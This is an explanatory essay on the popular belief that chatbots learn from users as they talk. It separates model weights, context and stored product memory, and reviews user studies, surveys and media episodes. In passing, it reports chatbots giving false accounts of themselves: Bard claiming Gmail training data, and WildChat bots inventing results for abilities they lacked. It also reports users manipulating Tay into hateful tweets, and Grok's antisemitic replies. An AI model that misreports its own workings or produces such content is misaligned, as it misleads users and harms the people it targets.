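# Folk theories of how deployed language models learn, and their influence on policy

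## How a chatbot stores what it is told

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Many people who use chatbots believe that the program learns from them as they type, and that what they tell it could appear in someone else's answer the next day. Employers have banned chatbots because of this belief, and it appears in guidance for judges, ethics rules for lawyers and some legislation. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, *Generative AI Digest* (2026), from the financial-data company S&P Global, still reported "a common perception" that generative AI applications can learn while in use.

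Social scientists call a belief of this kind a folk theory. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, defines folk theories as informal, often unspoken explanations that people use to make sense of a technology and decide what to do with it. Researchers and policymakers can hold a folk theory alongside a technical one, because "folk" describes the explanation, not the person. According to Lin, a folk theory typically starts from a real feature of current systems, which people then use to explain the whole system. The writer Ted Chiang's "blurry JPEG" of the web, for instance, began as an analogy about compression and became a folk theory when others used it to explain everything a model does. The belief that chatbots learn from conversation also starts from real features, several of which people conflate.

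### Weights and context

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any text. In a large model, they take up many gigabytes. Training sets the weights in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next. In the second phase, the developer trains the same weights further on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers. Those preferences supply a reward signal, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less likely. The developer then saves the weights as a checkpoint, a file that it can test and release.

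Inference means running the trained model to produce an answer. It reads the model's weights but doesn't change them. In *Training is not the same as chatting*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Clinton says that tens of thousands of identical servers load one file, which "never changes and is immutable once loaded". A user's next message can go to any server, and the conversation leaves the file unchanged.

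A chatbot can still follow a conversation because the product sends the conversation to the model again for every answer. The context is all the text that the model receives for one answer, including the conversation so far. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. Each request is "independent and stateless", so a programmer who wants a reply to the third line of the joke must send the first two lines again with it. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement and adds that a programmer can make up earlier replies that Claude never gave. The model will continue from the invented conversation, which suggests that it keeps no record of its own of what it has said.

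Both companies also offer to store the thread on their servers, so the programmer doesn't have to send it again. The model still receives the thread as text, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in it as input each time. Anthropic's version, which is in beta, deletes a thread within an hour of its last use.

If $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x$ for the context, the model produces a probability distribution $p(y \mid \theta, x)$ over possible answers $y$, and the product samples one answer from it. Only $x$ changes during a chat. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues generalize this in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They give a system an internal state $z_{s,t}$ after turn $t$ of session $s$, which may include weights, memories and earlier messages, and write its output as $p(\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. In a frozen system the state stays at its starting value, $z_{0,0}$,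 so the distribution depends only on the input. Because the answer is sampled, an unchanged system can still answer the same question in two different ways, so a new answer on Tuesday is weak evidence that the model learned something from Monday's conversation.

The context has a maximum length, called the context window. For one version of GPT-4o it was 128,000 tokens, or very roughly 96,000 words. A detail from early in a long chat can fall outside the window, and the chatbot then answers as if the user had never typed it.

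### A correction, and a correction to the correction

Willison has been collecting misunderstandings of this machinery for years. A June 2023 entry in the series *Misconceptions about large language models* reports the fear that ChatGPT could memorise anything people say to it and repeat it to other users. The 2024 post addressed this fear directly. Each new chat starts from scratch, but Willison reasoned that it seems natural to expect a talking computer to retain everything, because people update their knowledge as they talk and computers have better memories than people. Some of Willison's correspondents had wasted weeks pasting information into ChatGPT to "train" a better bot.

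Willison's post acknowledged that many providers' terms let them use conversations to improve their models, often by default, and that providers are secretive about how they do it. They probably also keep prompts for a while to deal with abuse, and a security breach could expose whatever they keep. Willison therefore called it "by no means an irrational position" to avoid chatbots for fear of contributing training data. The post disputed a narrower idea, that a model instantly memorises whatever anyone tells it and can use it in replies to others. A company that bans chatbots for that reason, Willison wrote, is acting on faulty information, and lawmakers might make the same mistake.

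The post's description of ChatGPT's new memory feature was soon out of date. It called the feature a fairly simple trick, in which the bot could record a short note during a chat, such as the user's name, and the product would add it to the context of later chats. In April 2025 OpenAI extended the feature to draw on all of a user's past chats. Shortly afterwards Willison gave ChatGPT a photograph of a dog and asked it to put the dog in a pelican costume. The resulting picture had a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay". When asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it fitted the setting and that Willison had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

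Willison (2025), in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, withdrew the earlier claim, which was "not true any more" for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan. Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, Willison explained that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary of past conversations and inserted it into the context at the start of each new chat. Free users began to get the feature in June 2025. Willison got ChatGPT to print the summary, which covered Willison's home town, fondness for pelicans, interest in database performance and average message length.

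The conversation no longer started empty, but the model's weights still had not changed. The sign came from a line of text in the context. If a stranger had pasted the same summary into a new account, the same model would have received the same prompt to draw the sign.

Product memory consists of notes or past chats that the provider stores outside the model and inserts into later contexts. The notes are ordinary sentences. One entry in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of the memories ChatGPT stored about its users, records that a user leans heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of money and limited access to doctors. Since software writes the notes, they can go beyond what the user said. The researchers compared entries with the original messages to see how faithful they were.

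To a user, a chatbot's memory feature can look exactly like learning. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a new version of the feature in June 2026, compares ChatGPT's answers with and without memory to a question about what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic checklist, while with memory it names the user's camera, housing and flash units and recommends a compatible part. OpenAI itself writes that the background process behind the feature lets ChatGPT "learn from many conversations". *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, compares the arrangement to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body instead.

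Whether to call this learning is partly a question of terminology. Pacchiardi and colleagues do, and they distinguish three kinds: learning in context, which lasts for one session; learning through storage, which lasts across sessions while the weights stay fixed; and learning in the parameters, which changes the weights themselves. Chatbots in wide use already do the first two. So a user who says "it has learned that I'm a vegetarian" is not mistaken, but would be wrong to infer that the model itself has changed and that everyone else who uses it now has access to the fact.

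### Three places where information can sit

Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory, which makes for a more durable correction than "it remembers nothing". Parametric memory is the compressed, lossy residue of the training text in the model's weights. Contextual memory is the text in the current context. External memory is everything the product stores outside the model, such as logs, user profiles, documents and search indexes. The product feeds some of this back into prompts.

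Lin describes two opposite misconceptions. Some people treat the chatbot as an ever-growing diary that knows their secrets, while others treat each reply as a fresh start and any continuity as a trick of the interface. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) reports both views among its participants, some of whom thought memory was part of the training data and others that it vanished with the chat window. People who hold the diary view assume that information is in the weights when it is actually in the context or a store. Those who hold the fresh-start view overlook the store, where Lin locates many of the privacy risks. Lin thinks it is more useful to ask where a given product keeps information, how it reuses it, and under what policy.

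The scheme has a gap for present purposes. Its layers are places, whereas people mostly worry about movement from one place to another, and the external layer contains things that move very differently. A saved note about a user goes into that user's next prompt. A log may sit on a disk until somebody deletes it. It helps, therefore, to split "it learns from me" into five claims:

1. *Live updating*: the conversation changes the weights while it is going on.
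2. *Product memory*: the product keeps text from the conversation and inserts it into the same user's later contexts.
3. *Logging*: the provider stores the conversation, whether or not it ever trains on it.
4. *Later training*: the provider uses the stored conversation, or the user's rating of it, to train a subsequent version of the model.
5. *Surfacing*: the user's information appears in an answer to another user.

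### A secret typed on a Monday

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for help with a memo and types in the name of an unannounced product, Project Heron. The name enters the context, where the model needs it to write the memo. Claims differ about what happens to the name after that.

To update a model live, the provider would have to run a training step during the chat and load the altered weights onto its servers. The name would then be available on Tuesday in a new chat, even with every memory feature switched off. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests this kind of updating. The researchers train a model on twenty facts in sequence, with each fact further altering the weights left by the last. They then ask about a fact without supplying its text, so anything the model learned from the training must come from the weights. For comparison, they put the fact into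 the prompt of the original model. Monday's chat resembles the comparison, because the name is in the prompt and the weights have not changed since Sunday.

Mainstream chatbots do not update their weights while in use, and providers have good reasons for this. New training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer adds that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every user's feedback. Live updating would also complicate certification, because, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out, the benchmark report, the safety review and the outside sign-off for a released model all refer to one specific set of weights. Mistakes would also be hard to undo. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* notes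 that nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. Researchers are working on these problems, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) compares adaptation through context with adaptation through weights.

Product memory is much more likely, because it requires only that the feature be on and that the software pick out the name as useful. On Tuesday the same user asks for help with an invitation, and ChatGPT suggests "Project Heron launch". According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting Monday's chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so the user has to delete both to remove the name. OpenAI may still keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. A temporary chat creates no memories, and OpenAI does not use it to improve its models, but it can draw on existing memories. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* tells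 users who want to prevent this to turn personalisation off before the conversation begins.

Logging requires even less, since the provider only has to keep a copy. OpenAI's service for programmers stores responses for 30 days by default, but the company does not train on that data without explicit consent, so the third claim can be true while the fourth is false. Logging has its own risk, because an employee or an intruder might read the log. The American Psychological Association warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI tool will likely have access to what they enter. Lin fairly criticises the warning for grouping together products that store and reuse data in different ways, but it is still sound advice for someone about to type "Project Heron" into an ordinary account.

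Later training depends on more conditions. The provider must have kept the chat, its terms and the user's settings must permit training, and the chat must pass any selection and filtering the company applies. The company must then train a model on the chat and put that model into service. OpenAI may train on both chats and remembered information from personal ChatGPT accounts while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from its business and education versions. Providers usually train in batches, though some products retrain within hours. Even if Monday's chat goes into a batch, the next model may have no usable trace of the name, because training on a text does not guarantee memorisation, which means retaining the text closely enough to reproduce it.

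The name Project Heron could reach another user through a model's weights only if the provider trained a new model on the chat, that model memorised the name, and the other user wrote a prompt that drew it out. A stranger who opens ChatGPT on Tuesday cannot get the name this way, because the model that answers finished its training before Monday's user typed anything. But if a software fault put one account's saved notes into another account's context, the model would use them as if they belonged there, and the name could reach a stranger within a day without any model having learned it.

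## What users believe happens to their conversations

Researchers have mostly studied people's beliefs about chatbots by interviewing about twenty people at a time, often asking them to draw where their words go. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, came closest to the five claims. In August 2023 they interviewed 19 people, 18 of whom used ChatGPT and one Microsoft's Bing chat. The participants reviewed their own chats, drew diagrams of how the system handled their input, and answered questions about storage and training. The researchers sorted the explanations into "mental models", roughly this literature's term for folk theories.

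### Ratings or training data

Eight of the 19 participants thought the system used their input only to judge its answers. If a user seemed satisfied, the system would learn to give more answers of that kind. Some instead thought ChatGPT stored well-received answers under the questions that prompted them and reused them when someone asked something similar. Ten others thought their input was training data that could shape future answers. Zhang and colleagues could not get a clear account from the remaining participant.

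The people who believed that models learn from ratings were partly right, since developers do train models on people's preferences between answers. But they wrongly assumed that the text of the conversation plays no part. One woman could not see how a zip code in her prompt could have anything to do with a later answer. However, each rating applies to a particular exchange, and a developer who trains on the rating normally trains on the exchange too. Unless someone removes the zip code first, a later model could in principle memorise it.

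Users who believed that ChatGPT learned from their conversations were making a reasonable guess. In June 2023, Willison wrote in *It's infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input* that he had expected OpenAI to look for trends in people's questions or use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, not feed in chats as raw text. The best available clue was OpenAI's 2022 account of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Annotators removed personal details from prompts that customers had submitted, then labellers wrote good answers to the prompts and ranked the model's own attempts. OpenAI disclosed only that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless the user turned this off. Willison had wanted to write something reassuring but didn't have enough information.

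The ten who thought their input was training data were therefore closer to OpenAI's stated policy. Eight of them believed their input improved a model shared by everyone. One man with a technical background said that if OpenAI trained on his data, there was "a possibility" of the model using it "as an output for somebody else". He was correct that data used in later training could surface in another user's conversation.

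Zhang and colleagues do not report when these eight expected it to happen. Someone who thinks strangers could get at a secret tomorrow and someone who thinks next year's model might contain it would both count as believing that "user input is training data", although only the second belief fits how ChatGPT works. So the study does not show how many of them believed in live updating, the belief Willison thought was behind some company bans.

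The other two of the ten believed that ChatGPT was training a personal model for each of them. One had noticed that the answers got much better as a conversation went on. The answers probably did improve, because each one drew on a longer context, but the model was the same one everyone else used. The other didn't want to share her account in case someone else's questions spoiled the model's training. ChatGPT didn't train personal models in 2023, but her caution makes more sense now that it stores notes about its users, because someone else using the account can change the notes and therefore the answers.

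Her answers also show how rough these categories are. She thought the model was hers alone, yet she hesitated to show ChatGPT her short stories because it might use them as "inspiration for other people". These beliefs are hard to reconcile, and she may never have had a reason to compare them before a researcher asked. Another participant said of the whole process, "I never thought about that before." Some of the mental models that interviewers record may be explanations that participants made up on the spot.

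Ten people in this small group of 19 believed that their words were training data, but only three of the 19 brought up memorisation, the risk that a chatbot would repeat those words to others, before the interviewers did. One of the three had typed a classmate's name and seen GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, add the classmate's school ID. After that, he gave ChatGPT his unpublished paper only a sentence or a few at a time so that it couldn't remember the whole paper. The provider would still receive every sentence, though it might be harder for a later model to reproduce the paper from scattered pieces. When the interviewers explained memorisation to the other 16, four were surprised and became more worried. Most of the rest were unconcerned, often because they thought they had shared nothing sensitive.

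### Memory taken for training

ChatGPT's memory feature gave users something new to explain. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* reports interviews with 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, most with a background in engineering, science or design. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up stored text and adding it to the prompt. The interviews focused on ChatGPT's version of memory.

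Some participants thought the memory feature worked by continuously training the shared model. A 22-year-old in naval engineering wondered whether it worked by "comprehensively collecting new information" and then training further on it. A design student asked whether the company took old chats, relabelled them and put them into the model, and worried that this had been going on from the start. This is not how the memory feature works, but the design student's version describes later training rather well.

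The researchers call this view "prevalent" but give no count, and they quote only these two people as holding it, both of whom put it partly as a question. Others came much closer to how the system works. One, a software engineering student, described a system that picks out points worth remembering and places them "in a separate 'memory'", which is nearly how ChatGPT's saved memories work. Others said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

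Another misconception the study lists is that memory lasts only within one chat window. This was true of ChatGPT before it could remember things across chats, and it is still true of chatbots that lack this feature or have it turned off. Opening a new chat to get away from a bad instruction is sensible, but it can fail if the product has saved the instruction as a note.

Interviews depend on what people can put into words, so other researchers have looked for beliefs in what people type. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, used WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations that people had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models but had no web access, could not run programs, and kept nothing from one session to the next, so any prompt that assumed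 one of these abilities was a sign of a possible misconception. The researchers used a language model to screen 11,429 conversations about Python programming, then checked by hand the 754 it flagged. They found at least one of eight possible misconceptions in 450 of those.

One of the eight was session memory. A user asked the chatbot to go back to "the previous programming problem you solved" and round the answers to dollars and cents, but the chatbot had no record of a previous problem. In an earlier round, the team had found 50 conversations with plausible misconceptions in a random sample of 500. Twenty of these involved access to the web and only four involved session memory. One involved "continuous training", a category that covered requests for the "latest" version of some software. This is weak evidence that users believe the chatbot learns from them, because a person could ask for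 the latest version while assuming that the developer updates the chatbot, or without assuming much at all.

O'Brien and colleagues caution that logs show what a prompt presupposes, not what its author believes, and that some users may just be trying things out. Annotators also often disagreed. Their agreement on 29 conversations from the earlier round was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the team dropped the vaguer categories. A bigger problem for this report is that users who believe a chatbot is learning from their program, and may show it to a competitor, have no reason to say so in a prompt and may not paste in the program at all. Users who expect the chatbot to remember last week's program, by contrast, will sooner or later refer to it.

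### The company behind the chatbot

Some people picture a chatbot without the company that would have to keep the logs. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, to start booking a New York hotel through both Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, using made-up personal details. Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used an add-on from the travel company Expedia. The participants then drew where they thought the data went.

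The 21 participants differed in how they drew Gemini handling their data. Four drew the chatbot as the main actor, which gathered their details and passed them to Google. Four drew it as an interface to Google, and four treated Gemini and Google as the same thing. The other nine drew the data going straight from the chatbot to the hotel service, with no parent company involved. For ChatGPT, all 21 drew the data going straight from the chatbot to Expedia and left out OpenAI. Twenty participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, compared with five about ChatGPT.

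Taken literally, the ChatGPT drawings include nobody who could keep a log or train a later model, but they do not show that all 21 people believed OpenAI kept nothing. Several participants expected chatbot companies to store their data and sell it or use it for advertising. Wang and colleagues had asked about a hotel booking with the Expedia logo on the screen, which may have influenced what people drew. Gemini also appeared to complete the booking itself, whereas ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish, which could account for some of the difference in worry. The study suggests that people infer where their data goes from what they can see, which does not include OpenAI's servers.

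### How common the beliefs are

These studies cannot be used to estimate how many people hold a belief. They draw on interviews with 58 people in all, in at least two countries, about products that have since changed. Lin cites some of this work as evidence that users misunderstand what the different layers of memory store and reuse, and it does support that claim. But employers and legislators cannot use it to determine whether the typical user fears too much or too little.

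In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults, weighted to represent the country, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. Searchlight found that 45% thought a chatbot answers a question by looking up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post analysing the full data, reports that 28% chose the intended answer, that the chatbot predicts which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% the database.

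The database answer is wrong about language models, but it's less wrong about products that also search the web, as Bing's and Google's chatbots already did in 2023. It also matters for the fear that a chatbot will repeat one user's words to another, because a database could store those words and show them to a stranger the next day without any training. At least one of Zhang and colleagues' participants expected users' conversations to be part of ChatGPT's knowledge base. Searchlight did not ask whether chatbots learn from their users, so it is unknown how many of its 45% would agree.

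When the survey asked how AI systems learned to write, 39% of respondents chose reading huge amounts of text, 33% chose rules written by programmers, and 23% chose people typing in answers to millions of questions, according to the post. The last answer is marked wrong in the post, though it is partly true, since developers do pay people to write example answers. None of these options mentioned conversations with users.

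No published representative poll seems to have asked people whether a chatbot learns from them while they talk to it. Large surveys tend to ask related questions. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, a Pew Research Center survey, Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson (2026) asked which technology comes to mind when people think of AI. Consumer Reports' *What CR Found Surveying Americans about Generative AI* describes a representative 2023 survey of 2,070 adults. A little under half said that chatbot companies should never store health information, and about three in ten found it acceptable to train a program on it. The survey distinguished storage from training, but it asked what companies should do, not what people thought they did.

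The closest available poll comes from DuckDuckGo, which has a stake in the answer because it sells privacy products, including a chatbot service it advertises as anonymous. Its *Survey* of June 2026 found that 53% of 1,944 US adults did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. Respondents came from an online panel with quotas for age, gender and region, and DuckDuckGo reported the results unweighted. The figure is still a rough sign that many people underestimate later training on their conversations. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a smaller study by Malki and colleagues in which many participants also had mistaken expectations about what opting out of training, or deleting data, would do.

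But DuckDuckGo asked people whether they knew things that it regarded as facts. Such a question can identify people who underestimate how much chatbots learn from conversations, but not those who overestimate it. Someone convinced that ChatGPT rewrites itself after every message would say they knew that chatbots train on conversations, and would be counted as well informed.

Asking "Does ChatGPT learn from your conversations?" would have the same problem. People could say yes because it remembers that they're vegetarian, because they have read the terms of service, or because they expect other users to be able to get what they typed out of it the next day. A better survey would ask, for example, whether a stranger could get a secret you told ChatGPT today, with its memory feature off, from the same version of ChatGPT tomorrow. It would then ask separately about the user's own later chats,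 the company's records and the next version of the model.

### Where the beliefs come from

Conversation is the obvious source of the belief that chatbots learn from their users, because people learn from conversation. Chatbots add to the impression by asking questions. The Bing user in Zhang and colleagues' study had told the chatbot that he missed his brother, who had died, and it asked for more. "He wanted to know everything," the user said of the chatbot. After such an exchange, it's hard to think that nothing at the other end has changed. The context within the chat has in fact changed, but the user can't see that the change stops there.

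Product design makes the claims even harder to tell apart. Companies call a store of notes "memory," the ordinary word for what a person retains from a conversation. In August 2023, the easiest way to keep ChatGPT from training on one's chats was a switch that also turned off chat history. Users could keep their history and still opt out through a separate form, but the link was in a help article, and none of Zhang and colleagues' participants found it unaided. Because one switch controlled both storage and training, users could reasonably think they were a single process. Several participants also expected the opt-out to work for one conversation at a time, like a browser's incognito mode, but it applied to the whole account.

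Some people ask the chatbot itself, and its answer can be false. In March 2023, in the week Google began releasing its chatbot Bard, the AI researcher Kate Crawford posted an exchange in which Bard listed its training data as public datasets, data from other companies, and "Google's internal data", including Gmail. The screenshot spread quickly, and news reports followed, including Business Insider's *Google's new Bard chatbot told an AI expert it was trained using* (2023). Google replied on Twitter that Bard "is not trained on Gmail data" and would make mistakes.

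Willison (2023), in *Don't trust AI to talk accurately about itself*, explained how Bard could produce such an answer without knowing whether it was true. A language model handles questions about itself the same way it handles any other question. After the words "Google's internal data", a mention of Search and Gmail is a likely continuation whether or not it is true. The model also could not have learned how it was made from its training text, because that text existed before the model did. Bard could search the web, so it might have found a correct description, but it either didn't search or garbled what it found.

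Other reasons to doubt the Gmail story were stronger than Google's denial. Google had published a description of the training data for LaMDA, the model behind Bard, and Willison reviewed it. Half the text was dialogue from public forums, the rest came from web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites, and none of it was email. Google also had strong reasons not to let its engineers read people's email or to release a chatbot that might repeat it. None of this proved that Bard wasn't trained on Gmail, because the published description was older than Bard.

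Google's later wording prolonged the suspicion. Google wrote on its Bard help page that "we do not use personal data from your Gmail" to improve Bard. An article excerpted in beSpacific's *Why won't Google give a straight answer on whether Bard was trained* argued that the words "personal" and "improve" left room for Google to have trained on other kinds of Gmail data, or at some earlier time. The wording is narrower than the reply on Twitter, but it isn't an admission. Google also stated on the help page that Bard "does not have the ability to determine these facts", so the answer in the screenshot was not evidence that Google had trained Bard on Gmail, and a denial would not have been evidence either.

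The same goes for a chatbot that promises to forget. "I don't store anything you tell me" is a likely sentence for a chatbot to produce, but the model can't see the provider's logs. "I'll remember that for next time" may be just as unfounded in a product with no memory. When WildChat users assumed the chatbot had an ability it lacked, it plainly refused in only a minority of the conversations that O'Brien and colleagues labelled. In others it hedged, or made up a result as though it had the ability. Current chatbots can often look up their maker's documentation, which may make their accounts of themselves accurate.

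## Public claims that chatbots teach themselves: Tay, ChatGPT's chemistry and Grok

News stories are another source of the belief that chatbots learn from their users. The oldest one that journalists still retell is about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft made Tay talk like a teenage girl and presented it as research into conversation. Within hours, Tay was praising Hitler and calling the Holocaust "made up" (The Intercept, 2025). Microsoft soon took it offline and apologised.

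### Tay and its users

Microsoft told people that Tay would learn from them, promising on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" and that this would make the experience more personal (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, 2016). When the offensive tweets spread, Microsoft explained that "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In Fortune, Ingram (2016) called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning". According to The Washington Times (2016), Tay first replied with what people had told it and then "learned to espouse" racist views.

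Much of what Tay tweeted required no learning, because a program can repeat a sentence without storing it afterwards. If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it repeated whatever came next, and people from the message board 4chan used this to make it say vile things. The Verge searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of users' words (report reproduced by Zeus News). But because Tay posted in public, anyone could screenshot a reply without the command and present it as Tay's own opinion.

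Some of the strange tweets came without a command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The AI Incident Database, an online catalogue of AI failures, gives this as an example of language that Tay had "internalized" from trolls. That's possible, but The Washington Times reported that Microsoft had also built Tay from "relevant public data" and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. A crude program could have combined Gervais, atheism and Hitler from the public data before any trolls talked to it.

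Better evidence of live updating would be a phrase that Tay could not have produced in the morning, learned from users that afternoon, and then used unprompted with someone else. Microsoft had the logs to look for such a case but seems never to have published one. The origin of "repeat after me" is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database describes it as built in, but according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built it in or Tay learned it. In its later apology, Microsoft put less weight on learning. The passage that The Independent quotes blames a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had "exploited a vulnerability in Tay".

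Tay may have changed its shared program as people talked to it, kept notes on each user, or done neither. The website's promise of a more personal experience fits note-keeping at least as well as live updates to the program. Even if Tay updated itself live, we could infer little about ChatGPT from that, because Microsoft released Tay a year before Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

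No poll seems to have measured how far Tay established the public's idea of a chatbot corrupted by its users, but it is the example journalists use. When xAI's chatbot Grok began praising Hitler in July 2025, at least four outlets mentioned Tay, and they described it differently. Jacobin's *Grok’s Antisemitic Meltdown Was Entirely Predictable* (2025) stated that Tay "learned from the data it was fed by users". The Intercept repeated Microsoft's complaint that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that users had "baited" it. The Independent grouped Tay with bots that were either tricked or drew on unfiltered text from the internet. Only Jacobin's version requires Tay to have learned anything from its users, though a reader who hears that trolls turned a chatbot into a Nazi in a day may well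 assume that it did.

### ChatGPT's chemistry

In March 2023 Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, posted on Twitter: "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry. It wasn't built into the model." He added that nobody had programmed it to learn chemistry and that it had "decided to teach itself, then made its knowledge available to anyone who asked". According to The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom*, Murphy's source was a presentation by the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns about the harms of technology.

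AI researchers objected at once. Gizmodo (2023) reported that Timnit Gebru, a former co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, asked the senator not to spread misinformation. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute replied, "Every sentence is incorrect." Mitchell (2023) explained in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* that ChatGPT contains no agent that could decide to study something, and that its developer trained it to model text that included a great deal of chemistry.

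Murphy answered that "teach itself" was "shorthand", that of course AI doesn't learn as a human does, and that the critics wanted to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology". Mitchell found this strange because many of the critics, including Mitchell, wanted the same transparency from technology companies that Murphy was pushing for.

The post can be partly defended as shorthand. OpenAI did not write rules of chemistry into ChatGPT. It trained a model to predict text, and some ability in chemistry came out of that, so "nobody programmed it to learn complicated chemistry" is defensible and "every sentence is incorrect" goes too far. But "decided" is wrong even as shorthand, because OpenAI chose to train the model and made it available to anyone who asked. Twitter users later attached a correcting note to the post. The note, which Vice quoted, began, "ChatGPT is a system of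 averages." This is another folk theory, because predicting the next token is not the same as averaging what people have written.

Murphy's claim was also about a different kind of learning from the one people feared with Tay. All of ChatGPT's chemistry was in the weights before the public could use the model, so no user had put it there. But someone who believed the post could reasonably expect the model to learn from users too, since a program that decides to teach itself chemistry might also decide to study whatever they type.

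Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House on AI policy, thought the senator was "genuinely concerned" and had fallen for other people's rhetoric. He told VentureBeat that such posts draw attention to machines with minds of their own and away from problems such as Black taxpayers being audited at three times the rate of white ones.

### A language PaLM already knew

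Three weeks later the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a claim that came closer to live updating. The correspondent Scott Pelley described AI systems that were "teaching themselves skills". According to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, a Google program had "adapted, on its own, after it was prompted in the language of Bangladesh", a language "it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google vice president, then told viewers that with very little prompting in Bengali "it can now translate all of Bengali". Together, the two remarks describe a program that learned a language because people typed prompts in it.

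The program was PaLM, a language model whose technology Google later used in Bard. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who is not related to Melanie Mitchell, pointed out that Google's own paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. Bengali made up only 0.026% of that data, according to BuzzFeed News, but the full dataset was enormous. The Daily Beast put the Bengali portion at roughly 194 million tokens, which would fill hundreds of books even at several tokens to a word. "By prompting a model trained on Bengali with Bengali," Mitchell wrote, "it will quite easily slide" into what it had learned. The prompt changed the context, which drew out an ability already in the weights.

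The linguist Emily Bender objected to Manyika's part of the claim as well. She asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it.

Google replied that it had never claimed PaLM wasn't trained on Bengali. Its spokesperson, Jason Post, told BuzzFeed News that Google had trained PaLM to complete sentences in many languages, including Bengali, but not to translate between them or answer questions. Post said PaLM "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said at a 2022 event that PaLM had never seen "parallel sentences" in Bengali and English, the matched pairs from which translation programs usually learn. That is a much more careful claim than the one made on television, that PaLM had not been trained to know Bengali.

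The Business Standard's *Google AI teaches itself Bangla* made the error worse by attributing Pelley's narration to Pichai, so that a journalist's mistake seemed to come from the head of the company. It also named Bard as the program that was teaching itself.

The same broadcast also included programs that do, in a reasonable sense, teach themselves. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, showed robot footballers run by a program that had spent about two weeks trying out moves and keeping those that worked. Its AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself tens of millions of times. Both programs learned from a reward signal, without human examples of good play. Developers now train language models partly in this way too, by rewarding them for correct answers to problems, so "taught itself" describes a 2026 chatbot somewhat better than it describes PaLM. But the developer still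 runs this training before releasing the model. The broadcast showed AlphaZero, the footballers and the Bengali prompts within a few minutes, and viewers had no way to tell that only the Bengali prompts involved someone using a finished program.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok replies in public on X, formerly Twitter, when a user tags it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler", recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and made antisemitic remarks about a user's surname. Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, switched off the chatbot's replies that afternoon.

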